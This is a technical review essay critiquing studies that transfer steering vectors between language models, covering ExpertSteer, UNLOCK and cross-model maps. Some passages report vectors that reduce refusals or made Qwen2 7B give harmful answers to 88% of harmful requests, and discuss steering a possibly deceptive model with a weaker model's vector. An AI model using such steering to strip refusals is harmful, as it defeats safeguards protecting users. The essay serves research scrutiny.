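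The Llama column is much harder to reconcile with that conclusion. Gemma's vector raised Llama's score to 65.30, a gain three quarters as large as the one from the medical expert's vector. Yet Gemma itself scored 31.81 on this exam, only a little above the 25 that guessing would give. Even after fine-tuning on medical data, it reached 51.93, nine points below unsteered Llama. Qwen scored far higher than Gemma, but its vector slightly lowered Llama's score. Llama's gain from Gemma's vector therefore probably didn't come from medical knowledge, and whatever caused it could also account for much of the gain from the expert's vector.

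The self-derived vectors may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers normally add a vector to the layer it came from. ExpertSteer instead chooses the pairs of layers with the lowest mutual information, a rule that would avoid pairing a layer with itself because a layer shares more information with itself than with any other. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they made an exception for the self-derived vectors. If they didn't, they added Llama's vectors to layers where those directions might mean something else.

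Despite this possible disadvantage, a self-derived vector gave the higher average in one of the paper's six comparisons. On the four general tests of reasoning and knowledge, Qwen averaged 78.52 with its own vector and 77.53 with the 14B expert's. On natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen's own vector raised its score from 71.00 to 80.12, while the 14B expert scored 75.66. A model can therefore outperform a larger one when steered with its own vector, at least on a task where it was not using all of its ability.

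The extraction method also mattered at least as much as the source. When Wang and colleagues kept the medical expert but replaced the RFM with the usual method, a difference in means, Llama's MedQA score fell to 42.56, three points below its unsteered score. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, gave 42.58. Llama's own vector, extracted with an RFM, gave 48.30. These results suggest that the expert's knowledge was not the main reason steering helped Llama. On Qwen, the expert's difference in means did help, though less than the RFM vector.

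### Whether knowledge moved

In maths, steering helped Llama more where the expert had no lead. On MATH500, the maths expert led Llama by 17 points, and steering added 2.4. On the maths subjects of MMLU, the expert scored 25.09, slightly below Llama's 25.48, yet steering raised Llama to 31.95. If steering transfers knowledge, the larger gain should have been on MATH500.

Qwen's financial scores show the same thing. On FPB, Qwen gained two points from a much weaker expert. The task is to classify the sentiment of sentences from financial news, so much of the skill lies in knowing how annotators label them. On the economics subjects of MMLU, the expert scored 56.20 and Qwen 62.49, and steering raised Qwen to 71.00, its largest gain in any of the three specialist fields.

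Another experiment used a Chinese version of Llama 3.1 8B as the expert and evaluated the steered models on five Chinese tests. Ordinary Llama started eight points behind the expert on average and gained 1.4 points from steering. Qwen started slightly ahead of the expert and gained 4.6.

These cases fit the overall pattern. Across the paper's 27 specialist scores (three targets, nine benchmarks), the correlation between the expert's lead and the target's gain works out at −0.12, or 0.21 without Gemma, which gained little on any benchmark. If steering transferred the expert's knowledge, the correlation should be stronger, even if knowledge transfers more easily in some subjects than in others.

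MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the Llama and Qwen targets and the maths expert all scored close to that on its maths subjects. Yet on GSM8K, where a model writes out its solution to a school-level problem, they scored 86.80, 89.20 and 91.60. Models that can do that should not need to guess at elementary mathematics. More likely, they had trouble giving their answers in the form MMLU expected, or the scoring failed to pick them up. That makes the test a poor measure of knowledge here, and the expert's 25.09 doesn't prove that it lacked the knowledge.

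The same problem appears with base models. Wang and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on four groups of MMLU subjects, and it scored between 24 and 27 in all of them. The original LLaMA-7B, an older and much weaker model, scored 35.7% on the whole exam when Li and colleagues tested it. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 36.70 on the maths subjects, ten points more than the instruction-tuned version, which is also surprising if the test measures mathematical ability.

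A fixed vector can easily correct faults of this kind. It might make a model more likely to reply with a letter, or reduce a bias toward choosing "A", much as one constant corrected the model that answered "yes" to every logic question. The model would then score higher on a medical exam without knowing any more about medicine.

This is unlikely to explain everything. Llama and Qwen scored well above chance on MMLU's medical subjects, and the expert's vector helped Qwen far more than the alternatives did. A specialist may distinguish medical text from other text more sharply, and so provide a cleaner direction. Outside vectors would then have a real advantage, but in eliciting what the model already knows. The steered model still receives at most ten vectors, and they are the same for a question about Gaucher disease as for one about Fabry disease.

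### Missing controls

Wang and colleagues report no results for random vectors. Raj's experiments included three kinds of control vector, and a similar test here would give random directions the same search over 90 combinations of layers and strengths. With so many attempts, even a meaningless vector might correct a preference for one letter. It would also help to test the vector with its sign reversed, because if both versions raised the score, the direction towards medicine could hardly be the reason.

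The ExpertSteer paper doesn't explain how the models' output was turned into a choice among the options, which matters a great deal when scores are near chance. It also doesn't report significance tests. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that the test used 500 questions, so Llama's rise from 86.80 to 88.40 would amount to eight more correct answers. On MATH500, Llama gained 12 correct answers out of 500. The medical gains are more solid, because MedQA and the medical part of MMLU each have roughly a thousand questions, and its scores on them rose by six to eight points.

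Nine of the 45 gains on the main benchmarks were smaller than one point. Random variation would normally turn a few gains that small into losses, so it is slightly surprising that none of the 45 scores fell. Repeating the experiments with new samples of training and test questions would show how stable the small gains are.

The comparison with other steering methods may also be uneven. The paper describes searching for the best settings for ExpertSteer but not for the other methods. Contrastive activation addition lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 86.80 to 55.20, a loss that weaker steering would presumably have avoided.

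The most informative test would combine random vectors with Dingeto's recognition test. If expert vectors produced a larger gain than random vectors on questions whose answers the target did not recognise before steering, that would be good evidence of transfer.

### Later work

No independent replication of ExpertSteer appears to have been published. ExpertSteer was also tested on only three target models, which is few for a method meant to work between any two models. *Steering off Course*, by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, retested three other steering methods that earlier studies had tried on only a handful of models. It used up to 36 models from 14 families and found that results varied substantially between models.

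Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) discuss ExpertSteer in *Thinking in Different Spaces* but build the map differently. They fit a linear map on pairs of activations, one from each model for the same question, and check it by shuffling the pairs. With the correct pairs, the map explained 34% of the variance in the target's activations on questions about truthfulness, but with shuffled pairs it did worse than always predicting the average. This check would not test ExpertSteer's encoder, because shuffling the target's activations would leave the encoder unchanged.

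Armstrong and colleagues also found that a larger expert isn't necessarily better. A 70B version of Llama 3 consistently corrected fewer of the targets' errors than the 8B version. They attribute this partly to the information lost when a map squeezes the 70B model's 8,192 numbers into a much smaller space. They had also compressed that model's weights to four bits to fit it on their hardware.

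## UNLOCK: moving reasoning directions between large and small models

If a steering vector carried its source's knowledge, a large model should usually be a better source than a small one. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this with UNLOCK by moving reasoning directions from large models to small ones, and from small to large, in seven model families. Their low-rank map uses activations from both models, so it avoids the main fault of ExpertSteer's encoder. They found that small sources often did at least as well as large ones, and concluded that the method brings out abilities the target already has.

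### Getting a direction without labels

UNLOCK needs a source model in two states, one that shows an ability and one that doesn't. For step-by-step reasoning, both states are the same base model with different prompts. The direct prompt asks the model to solve a question and put the answer at the end. The reasoning prompt asks it to reason step by step. For mathematics, the two states are a base model and its post-trained version, which both read the reasoning prompt. For each question $q_i$, the researchers subtract one activation from the other at the last token of the prompt:

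$$v_i = h_{\text{with}}(q_i) - h_{\text{without}}(q_i).$$

This requires only questions, not correct answers. In the reasoning experiments, the source model has the same weights in both states, so the vector captures the effect of an instruction. It also captures a difference in punctuation, because the direct prompt ends in a colon and the reasoning prompt ends in a full stop.

The researchers either average the differences, or subtract the average from each and take the first principal component of what remains. The two methods can give very different vectors. Suppose two questions shift the activation by $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. The average is $(3, 0)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, so the principal component is $(0, 1)$, at right angles to the average.

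The principal component thus leaves out the shift that all the questions share, which most steering methods are designed to find. Yet it was the better choice in 11 of the 24 combinations of models and tests for which the paper lists the best settings. If such different vectors work about equally well, probably neither is the single direction for reasoning.

### An intervention that preserves length

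After translating the vector, UNLOCK adds it at every layer to the activation of the latest token. It first scales both to length 1, then restores the activation's original length:

$$\tilde h = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad h' = \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\tilde h}{\lVert \tilde h \rVert}.$$

Suppose $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, the steering vector points along $(1, 0)$, and $\alpha = 0.5$. Scaling $h$ to length 1 gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, and adding $\alpha$ times the unit vector $(1, 0)$ gives $(1.1, 0.8)$. Scaling the result back to length 5 gives about $(4.0, 2.9)$. The activation has turned about 17 degrees towards the steering vector, and its length is unchanged.

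This makes $\alpha$ comparable between models whose activations differ greatly in size. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a common choice in the experiments, the intervention at one layer can rotate an activation by at most about six degrees, though the effects build up across layers. The scaling also discards the length of the source's vector, so if post-training changed two sources in the same direction but changed one ten times as much, the target would receive the same intervention from both.

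### The Master Key Hypothesis

The paper takes its title from the Master Key Hypothesis, which holds that a capability corresponds to a direction in a low-dimensional part of a model's activation space, and that a linear map can carry this direction to another model. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the directions for one capability in two models, there may be projections $P_1$ and $P_2$ onto a few dimensions, and a linear map $f$, such that

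$$P_2(v_2) \approx f\big(P_1(v_1)\big).$$

The hypothesis combines the linear representation hypothesis with the Platonic one, and extends both from concepts to abilities.

The obvious way to test the translated direction is to compare it with the target's own direction, $v_2$. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report this comparison. They measure whether accuracy rises, which is weaker evidence that the directions match, because Tan, Le and Williams-King found that nearly perpendicular vectors could elicit the same answers.

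They do test whether the direction is low-dimensional. They stack the differences $v_i$ into a matrix $X$, take the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$, and divide each by their total to get shares $\tilde\lambda_j$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_j \tilde\lambda_j \log \tilde\lambda_j,$$

and $e^H$ is roughly the number of directions that matter. Four equal shares would give $e^H = 4$. Across the datasets, $e^H$ levelled off between 4 and 12, in models with at least 1,024 numbers per token.

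However, they didn't subtract the average difference first, so any shift common to all the questions counts as one large direction. Such a shift is likely because every prompt ends in the same words. A low $e^H$ is therefore good evidence that the two states differ consistently, but it isn't evidence that the difference consists of reasoning ability.

### Step-by-step reasoning

A vector from the 14B model raised Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy on MATH with the direct prompt from 8.0% to 20.1%. The reasoning prompt without steering gave 17.9%. The table shows averages over GSM8K, MATH and SVAMP (a set of arithmetic word problems) for all 12 transfers between base models of the same family.

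| Target | Source | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 14B | 20.4 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 7B | 30.1 | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 7B | 9.8 | 21.2 | 24.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1B | 21.1 | 46.1 | 46.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 13B | 21.1 | 36.4 | 46.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 7B | 32.7 | 43.0 | 54.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9B | 16.2 | 17.9 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2B | 9.2 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
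| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7B | 24.2 | 56.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 73.9 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8B | 77.0 | 77.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4B | 76.4 | 79.2 | 75.9 |

Steering improves a target model about as much as the reasoning prompt does. The two gains have a correlation of 0.96 over the 12 rows, and targets that hardly respond to the prompt also hardly respond to the vector. The source model's size has little to do with how much the target improves.

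Some of the largest gains also start from suspiciously low scores. With the direct prompt, Gemma-2-9B scored below Gemma-2-2B on all three tests, including 3.0% against 5.8% on GSM8K. With the reasoning prompt, the 9B model reached 66.6% and the 2B model only 13.3%, so the 9B model can't be worse at arithmetic in general. The direct prompt evidently works badly for it, which leaves more room for a vector to raise its score.

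### The asymmetry between large and small

Balasubramanian and colleagues report that moving a direction from a small model to a large one typically works better than the reverse. Their clearest case is Gemma 2, where the 9B model gained 44.4 points on average from the 2B model's vector, and the 2B model gained 1.6 points from the 9B model's. They suggest that a larger model contains all of a smaller model's mechanisms and more. If so, a small model's vector can activate circuits that the large model already has, while a large model's vector may require reasoning that the small model lacks the capacity to represent.

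But the 2B model is large enough to score much higher. Its post-trained version, which is the same size, scored 60.3% on GSM8K, compared with 9.5% for the steered base model. Similarly, the post-trained OLMo-2-1B scored 63.7%, compared with 20.5% for its steered base model. These small base models lacked training, and the vectors didn't make up for it.

The asymmetry is also less regular than the Gemma result suggests. Going from small to large gave the bigger gain in four of the six pairs of models. Qwen2.5 showed the opposite. The 1.5B model gained 32 points with the direction from the 7B model, but the 7B model gained nothing with the direction from the 1.5B model. The 7B model often reasoned step by step even with the direct prompt, so there was little left to elicit.

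All these comparisons between small-to-large and large-to-small transfer change the target model as well as the source. OLMo-2-7B is the only target that received reasoning vectors from both a smaller and a larger model in its family. It did better with the 1B source than with the 13B source, but almost the whole difference comes from GSM8K, where it scored 63.4% with the 1B source and 36.1% with the 13B source. The scores were 15.1% and 14.3% on MATH, and 59.7% and 58.7% on SVAMP.

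On that test, the two sources also had very different settings. A search on development questions had picked the average difference, a map of rank 1,024 and a strength of 0.5 for the 1B source. For the 13B source, it had picked the principal component, a map of rank 1 and a strength of 0.1. At rank 1, the 13B model could determine only the sign of the push at each layer, so its result is very weak evidence about the quality of its own direction. The researchers describe good settings as lying in small "pockets", and the search may have found a better one for the 1B source.

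### What the target's own vector can do

These experiments don't compare the transferred vector with one derived from the target model itself. Deriving that vector would take almost no extra work, because it only requires running the target on the same two prompts as the source, without an alignment map. Two other papers make a similar comparison.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered the same two Gemma 2 base models with their own vectors. Each vector was the average difference between the model's activations with and without eight worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, the 2B model rose from 5.8% to 12.1% and the 9B model from 22.3% to 53.4%. The larger model again gained far more, even though no vectors were transferred between models, so the asymmetry in Gemma 2 probably comes from differences between the two target models.

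Xie's figures aren't strictly comparable with those for UNLOCK, because the prompts and scoring differ and the unsteered 9B model started at 22.3% instead of 3.0%. Still, they are close enough that it is hard to see any contribution from the other model. The 2B model reached 9.5% with the 9B model's vector, less than with its own, and the 9B model reached 60.1% with the 2B model's vector, somewhat more than with its own.

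Starting the answer with the word "First" did as well as steering with the 9B model's own vector. The steered model consistently began its answers that way, and when Xie added the word without steering, accuracy rose to 53.9%. On SVAMP, the vector lowered accuracy from 64.7% to 54.5%.

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of self-derived direction in instruction-tuned models. One was the average difference between a reasoning prompt and a direct one. The other came from sparse autoencoder features that they selected on training questions and activated only at the first step of the answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

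| Model | Direct prompt | Average difference | Autoencoder feature | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 68.4 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 34.6 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4 | 16.2 | 74.0 | 78.1 |

The average difference worked well on Llama but not on Qwen. If someone had tested only that method on Qwen, an outside vector that raised the score by 20 points would have seemed to transfer an ability. The autoencoder results show that Qwen already had the ability and that the average-difference vector had failed to elicit it. A control that uses the model's own vectors should therefore include more than one way of finding them.

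The same features gave little or no benefit on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, where Llama's score fell from 28.7% to 28.2%. Starting a chain of reasoning helps a model with sums it can do in steps, but it doesn't give it chemistry knowledge it lacks. The reasoning prompt didn't help on GPQA either, so the failure isn't specific to steering.

### Vectors from another family

Balasubramanian and colleagues also added reasoning vectors from Qwen1.5 to models from other families, using Qwen's post-trained chat model as the "with" state. Gemma-2-9B averaged 53.8% over the three tests with a vector from the 14B Qwen model and 47.4% with one from the 7B. It had averaged 53.6% with a vector from the 2B Gemma model.

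They were surprised that an unrelated model worked as well as a related one, and took this as evidence that different model families represent capabilities in similar ways. That may be so, but sources as different as a 2B Gemma and a 14B Qwen brought the target to almost the same score, just under the 57.4% it reached with the reasoning prompt alone. The simplest explanation is that the target's own ability limits the score.

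The result for OLMo-2-7B fits this too. The model reached 51.6% on GSM8K with the 14B Qwen model's vector and 53.8% with the reasoning prompt. These experiments cover only step-by-step reasoning. The paper has no results for moving mathematical post-training between families, which would be closer to what Wang and colleagues attempted with their maths expert.

### Moving the effect of post-training

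The mathematics experiments are a harder test of the elicitation limit because the source model receives the reasoning prompt in both states, so the vector represents whatever post-training added beyond that prompt. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested it on AGIEval-Math, DeepMind Math, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, in two settings that use different data to compute the vector.

In the task-conditioned setting, UNLOCK uses 32 questions held out from each test to compute the vector, fit the map and tune the hyperparameters. In the task-agnostic setting, it computes the vector and the map from the much larger MATH dataset, tunes the hyperparameters on two other problem sets, and keeps everything fixed for all four tests.

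In the paper's leading result, from the task-agnostic setting, a vector from the 4B model raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 61.1% to 71.3% on AGIEval-Math, above the post-trained 14B model's 67.8%. In the other direction, the 14B model's vector raised the 4B base model from 52.3% to 58.9% in the task-conditioned setting but lowered it to 49.5% in the task-agnostic one.

Averaged over the four tests, which model gained more depended on the data. With task-agnostic data, the 14B model gained 6.4 points and the 4B model lost 0.5. With task-conditioned data, the 14B model gained 1.8 points and the 4B model gained 4.3. The researchers suggest that a small target needs a vector closely matched to the task, while a large target benefits more from a general one. The difference could also be noise, because one question in a set of 32 is worth about three percentage points, and a search over many settings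 can easily pick one that scored well by chance.

### Larger is not the same as stronger

In the 14B result, the smaller source model was the stronger one. In the researchers' tests, the post-trained 4B model scored 75.6% on AGIEval-Math and the post-trained 14B model scored 67.8%. The 4B model also scored higher on the other three tests. The result therefore doesn't show a weak model improving a strong one, and transferred knowledge could also explain it.

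It is unclear why the 4B model did so well. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen's own scores on the 2025 AIME: 19.1% for the original 4B model, 20.9% for the original 8B model, and 47.4% for a later 4B release. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't specify which 4B release they used, but if it was the later one, their source model was unusually good at mathematics.

The testing conditions may also have lowered the post-trained models' scores. The researchers left out the chat template, the markers that these models expect around a user's message, and limited answers to 4,096 tokens. The post-trained 14B model scored 27.9% on Minerva Math, below its own base model's 34.7%. NVIDIA's 14B Nemotron model, built for reasoning, scored 9.1% on OlympiadBench, while the base version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 20.0%. Specialist training is unlikely to have halved a model's ability, so the test more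 likely failed to capture all of it. Beating the post-trained 14B model is therefore less impressive than it appears, since that model might have scored higher under its normal conditions.

A small source model may have learned some of its skill from larger models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen distilled the original 4B, 8B and 14B models from teachers with 32 or 235 billion weights. If the source was the original 4B model, its vector may reflect behavior it learned from models much larger than the 14B target.

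Larger teachers aren't reliably better in ordinary distillation either. In one experiment in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a teacher with 3.8 billion weights produced a better student than one with 8 billion.

A fairer test of strength keeps the target the same and changes the source. The paper's appendices contain several such cases, because the researchers also used models specially trained in mathematics. The table gives average scores over the four tests, with gains in percentage points.

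| Target (base model) | Post-trained source | Source's score | Target unsteered | Gain, task-conditioned | Gain, task-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 42.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 62.9 | 42.7 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.6 | 40.4 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DLER-R1-7B | 65.0 | 40.4 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | 59.0 | 10.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
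| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 4B | 45.7 | 27.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison, since both sources have eight billion weights and the target is the same. The mathematical specialist scored 13 points higher than the ordinary model, but its vector raised the target's score by less than one point more than the ordinary model's vector did. Using a stronger source seems to improve the vector only a little.

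Qwen2.5-14B improved even with a vector from a 1.5B model that scored 13 points below it. The smaller model can't have had much mathematical knowledge that the 14B model lacked. The vector from the 7B specialist gave about three points more in the task-agnostic setting. The specialist's extra knowledge could be the reason, but so could its size or a sharper contrast between its two states.

If vectors transferred ability, the Gemma 3 4B base model should have gained the most, because it averaged 10.8% and its source averaged 59.0%. It gained less than three points, about 8% of the gap to its own post-trained version. The researchers attribute this to the base model's lack of mathematical ability, but a badly fitted map could produce the same result. A comparison with Gemma's own vector would help separate the two explanations.

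### How the answers changed

The steered models mostly seem to use the knowledge they already had in a more orderly way. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that steering narrowed the first words of mathematics answers to a few standard openings, such as "To solve the" or "Step 1". In Sinii and colleagues' experiments, the word "To" alone accounted for much of the gain from reinforcement learning. Nobody has tested whether adding these openings by hand would reproduce the gains from UNLOCK.

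The answers also became longer. In the reasoning experiments, accuracy rose along with length, so the extra text wasn't just padding. In mathematics, the steered models usually wrote more before reaching a correct answer, and their wrong answers contained fewer repeated passages. Steering also made some models follow the required answer format more reliably, though rarely those larger than 7B.

In one question, the mean of a row of Pascal's triangle is 51.2, and the model must find the row's number, $n$. Both with and without steering, the model correctly worked out that the mean is $2^n/(n+1)$. Without steering, it then tried $n = 10$, 11 and 12, moving further from the target each time, and never finished. With steering, it started lower, trying $n = 6$, 7 and 8 before finding that $n = 9$ was right.

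A correct answer doesn't always mean better reasoning, though. When asked for the fourth root of 1,134,508,901 to the nearest integer, the unsteered model worked out that the root was between 183 and 184 but answered 183. The steered model wrote that a calculator gave 183.57 and rounded this to 184, the correct answer. It had no calculator, and the root is about 183.53. The paper presents this as improved coherence, but we can't tell it from a lucky guess by checking only the final answer.

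### Can a vector introduce an absent capability?

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that UNLOCK can activate an ability that is dormant in the target model but can't introduce one that is absent. Their evidence supports the first claim well. No experiment could contradict the second, because they define a capability as latent if prompting or steering can bring it out and absent if a model needs training to acquire it.

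They try to predict success in advance with a second distinction. Let $m(M)$ be a base model's average score on a capability and $m(M^{*})$ the score of its post-trained version. The capability is "atomic" for that model if post-training adds almost nothing,

$$m(M^{*}) - m(M) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small threshold, and "non-atomic" otherwise. Step-by-step reasoning is atomic for Qwen1.5-7B, which scored 64.4% on GSM8K with the reasoning prompt before post-training and 58.1% after it. An atomic capability should be easy to elicit.

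The prediction holds only partly. Steering improved mathematics in Qwen3 even though post-training had added a lot of mathematical ability, while step-by-step reasoning, supposedly a simple capability, barely changed in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers acknowledge this and call their definitions "functionally incomplete". They would prefer to define atomicity by how well a capability can be isolated in activation space. Unless isolation can be measured without steering, that definition could overlap even more with the outcome it is meant to predict.

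Like the ExpertSteer paper, the UNLOCK paper doesn't compare its vectors with random ones. That comparison matters here because the method searches over four settings at once and sometimes uses rank 1, where the source model contributes almost nothing.

Testing with Dubiński and colleagues' arbitrary rule would avoid the circular definition, because no target model can have already learned the rule. A researcher could fine-tune a small model on the rule, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and translate the difference into a larger model that was never trained on the rule. If the larger model then predicted the rule's outputs better than it did with random vectors, some of the rule would have transferred between models.

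## Experiments in which a weaker model steers a stronger one

Balasubramanian and colleagues used vectors from small models to raise the test scores of large ones. Other researchers steer large models with small models' vectors because small models are cheaper to study, or because they would trust a direction found in a small model more than one found in a large model.

### The detective-story proposal

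A 2023 comment on an online forum proposed steering a stronger model with a weaker model's vector when the stronger model's own vector might not be trustworthy. Suppose researchers want GPT-2 XL to write detective stories, but worry that a vector computed from its own activations would do something else, perhaps because the model is deceptive. They could compute the vector at layer 3 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and use a fitted linear map to translate it for layer 12 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48. They would then add the translated vector at that layer.

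If GPT-2 XL then wrote more detective stories, this would be good evidence that the vector means what it seems to mean. The researchers choose the vector for its effect in the small model, and they choose the map for how well it predicts one model's activations from the other's. Neither choice depends on what the large model writes, whereas training a vector on the large model's outputs would favor any direction that produces the right text, whatever the mechanism. Success by chance is also unlikely, because a random direction in GPT-2 XL's 1,600-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.025 with the right one. The best explanation of a success would be that both models represent detective stories along directions that the map matches up.

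This reasoning holds only under two conditions. First, the map must be fitted on texts unrelated to the vector. A map fitted on the few texts that define the vector gives back the large model's own vector, or something close to it, which brings back the original worry. Second, random vectors of the same length must not have the same effect. Most experiments also tune the layer and strength on the large model's outputs. This weakens the argument a little, but tuning two settings is very unlikely to turn an unrelated direction into one that steers the model toward detective stories.

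### Refusal and response language in Gemma 2

Bello and colleagues' experiment meets the first condition. They fitted maps from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B on ten million tokens of ordinary text, with chatbot conversations mixed in for the instruction-tuned versions. They then used a map to translate a vector that reduces refusals. The translated vector had about the same effect as the 9B model's own over a range of strengths. But with 15 responses at each strength, each response accounts for almost seven percentage points, so the test could have missed a fairly large difference.

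They also used the multiple-choice datasets on which Tan and colleagues had found steering unreliable. For each question, they measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer to the other, first with its own vector and then with the translated one. The two sets of preferences correlated highly on most tasks and differed little in size. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two vectors that had no effect would also produce identical preferences.

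Like the ExpertSteer encoder, Bello and colleagues' map adds a constant offset to every translated vector. Sending a random vector through the same map would show how much the offset contributes.

Bello and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who mainly used a non-linear autoencoder as the map and trained it on the same data as the steering vectors. Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with linear maps.

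Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used the same two sizes of Gemma but dropped the offset. Their vectors change the language of an answer. They gave the models 163 English requests that did not specify a language for the answer, and counted the answers in the language the vector was meant to produce. The table shows eight of their 20 languages.

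| Language | 2B with its own vector | 9B with its own vector | 9B with the 2B's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 69% | 7% | 56% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 2% | 1% |

The 9B model's own vectors averaged 32% over all 20 languages, and the translated ones averaged 22%. The model's own vectors did better in 12 languages. The translated vectors did far better in French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese.

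The French result shows that an outside vector can beat the target's own by 60 points without adding anything that the target lacked. The 9B model already knows French, but its own vector worked poorly, for reasons that Chen and colleagues don't identify, and a weaker model's vector raised the score from 9% to 69%. On a test of knowledge, a rise like this could be mistaken for a transfer of knowledge.

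A failed transfer doesn't mean that either model lacks the concept. For Greek, each model had a vector of its own that worked more than 80% of the time, but the vector mapped from one model to the other almost never worked. Chen and colleagues found that transfer worked better for languages that are common in web text. They had fitted the map on mostly English web text, which probably contained too little Greek to fit it well for that language.

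Results were weaker for vectors that make a model follow formatting instructions. No translated vector beat the receiving model's own, although some matched it, and transfer from small models to large ones was generally poor. Chen and colleagues computed these vectors at the end of a chat prompt, just after the special tokens that mark whose turn it is. Those tokens never occur in the web text used to build the map. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples.

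Chen and colleagues separately measured how much the map loses. They ran text through the first 20 layers of the 2B model, translated the activations, and let the 9B model finish the computation. The combination's average error in predicting the next token (cross-entropy) was 3.28, worse than both the 9B model alone (2.36) and the 2B model alone (2.52).

### How much depends on the texts behind the map

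Huang and colleagues took a vector for harmful answers from Qwen2 0.5B and used it to steer Qwen2 7B. Without steering, the 7B model gave no harmful answers to 50 harmful requests. With its own vector, 88% of its answers were harmful. With the 0.5B model's vector, 88% were harmful according to their graph, or 86% according to their text.

The vector never got above 54% in the 0.5B model. The same concept from the same source therefore had a much larger effect in the stronger model, perhaps because the smaller one often fails to write any usable answer. This fits the capacity limit, since the receiving model seems to determine how large an effect a vector can have.

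However, the experiment is poor evidence for the detective-story argument. Huang and colleagues fitted this map on the texts that define harmfulness, for which they list only 128 examples, so the translated vector is probably close to the 7B model's own harmfulness vector.

In their other experiments, they moved the harmfulness vector from each of three models of 7 to 8 billion weights to each of the others. On average, the receiving models' own vectors produced harmful answers 95% of the time, and translated vectors did so 94% of the time when the map was fitted on texts for the same concept. When the map was fitted on texts for a different concept, the average fell to 51%, with single results ranging from 32% to 94%. Something does transfer between these families, but the drop suggests that the near-perfect agreement in the main results depends heavily on the choice of texts.

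Lee and colleagues avoid the problem because their map uses no texts. They steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models for the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had tested. In most cases, the probability of the answer matching the behaviour changed with steering strength much as it did with the 8B model's own vector. They also translated a toxicity vector between four sizes of GPT-2 and subtracted it while the models continued 1,199 prompts known to lead to toxic text. The translated vectors usually reduced toxicity about as much as each model's own vector.

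### Shorter reasoning in models with up to 235 billion weights

Bello and colleagues asked how large the size difference could get before such transfers fail, and whether a model with 100 million weights could steer one with 70 billion. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested a gap of more than a hundredfold, transferring from Qwen3-1.7B to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The aim was to make thinking models check their work less often.

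The vector comes from an unusual procedure. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one of which describes an activation in words while the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko trained such a pair for the 1.7B model and took one of that model's solutions to a competition problem. In 35 places, the next paragraph began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait". At each of these, Vitenko edited the description so that it predicted an ordinary next step instead, and rebuilt the activation from both versions. If $R$ is the model that rebuilds activations, $e_i$ the description at place $i$ and $e_i'$ the edited one, then

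$$\delta_i = R(e_i') - R(e_i),$$

and the steering vector is the average of the $\delta_i$, each first scaled to length 1. Vitenko added it at paragraph breaks once the model had written 256 tokens. On GSM8K, the 1.7B model then wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.82 points of accuracy.

For the larger models, Vitenko fitted a linear map on text that both models had processed and used separate questions to choose a steering strength for each model. The table shows results on 400 questions from MATH and on 128 harder competition problems. Strength is relative to the length of the activation, and accuracy changes are in percentage points.

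| Model | Strength | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy, MATH | Accuracy, competitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

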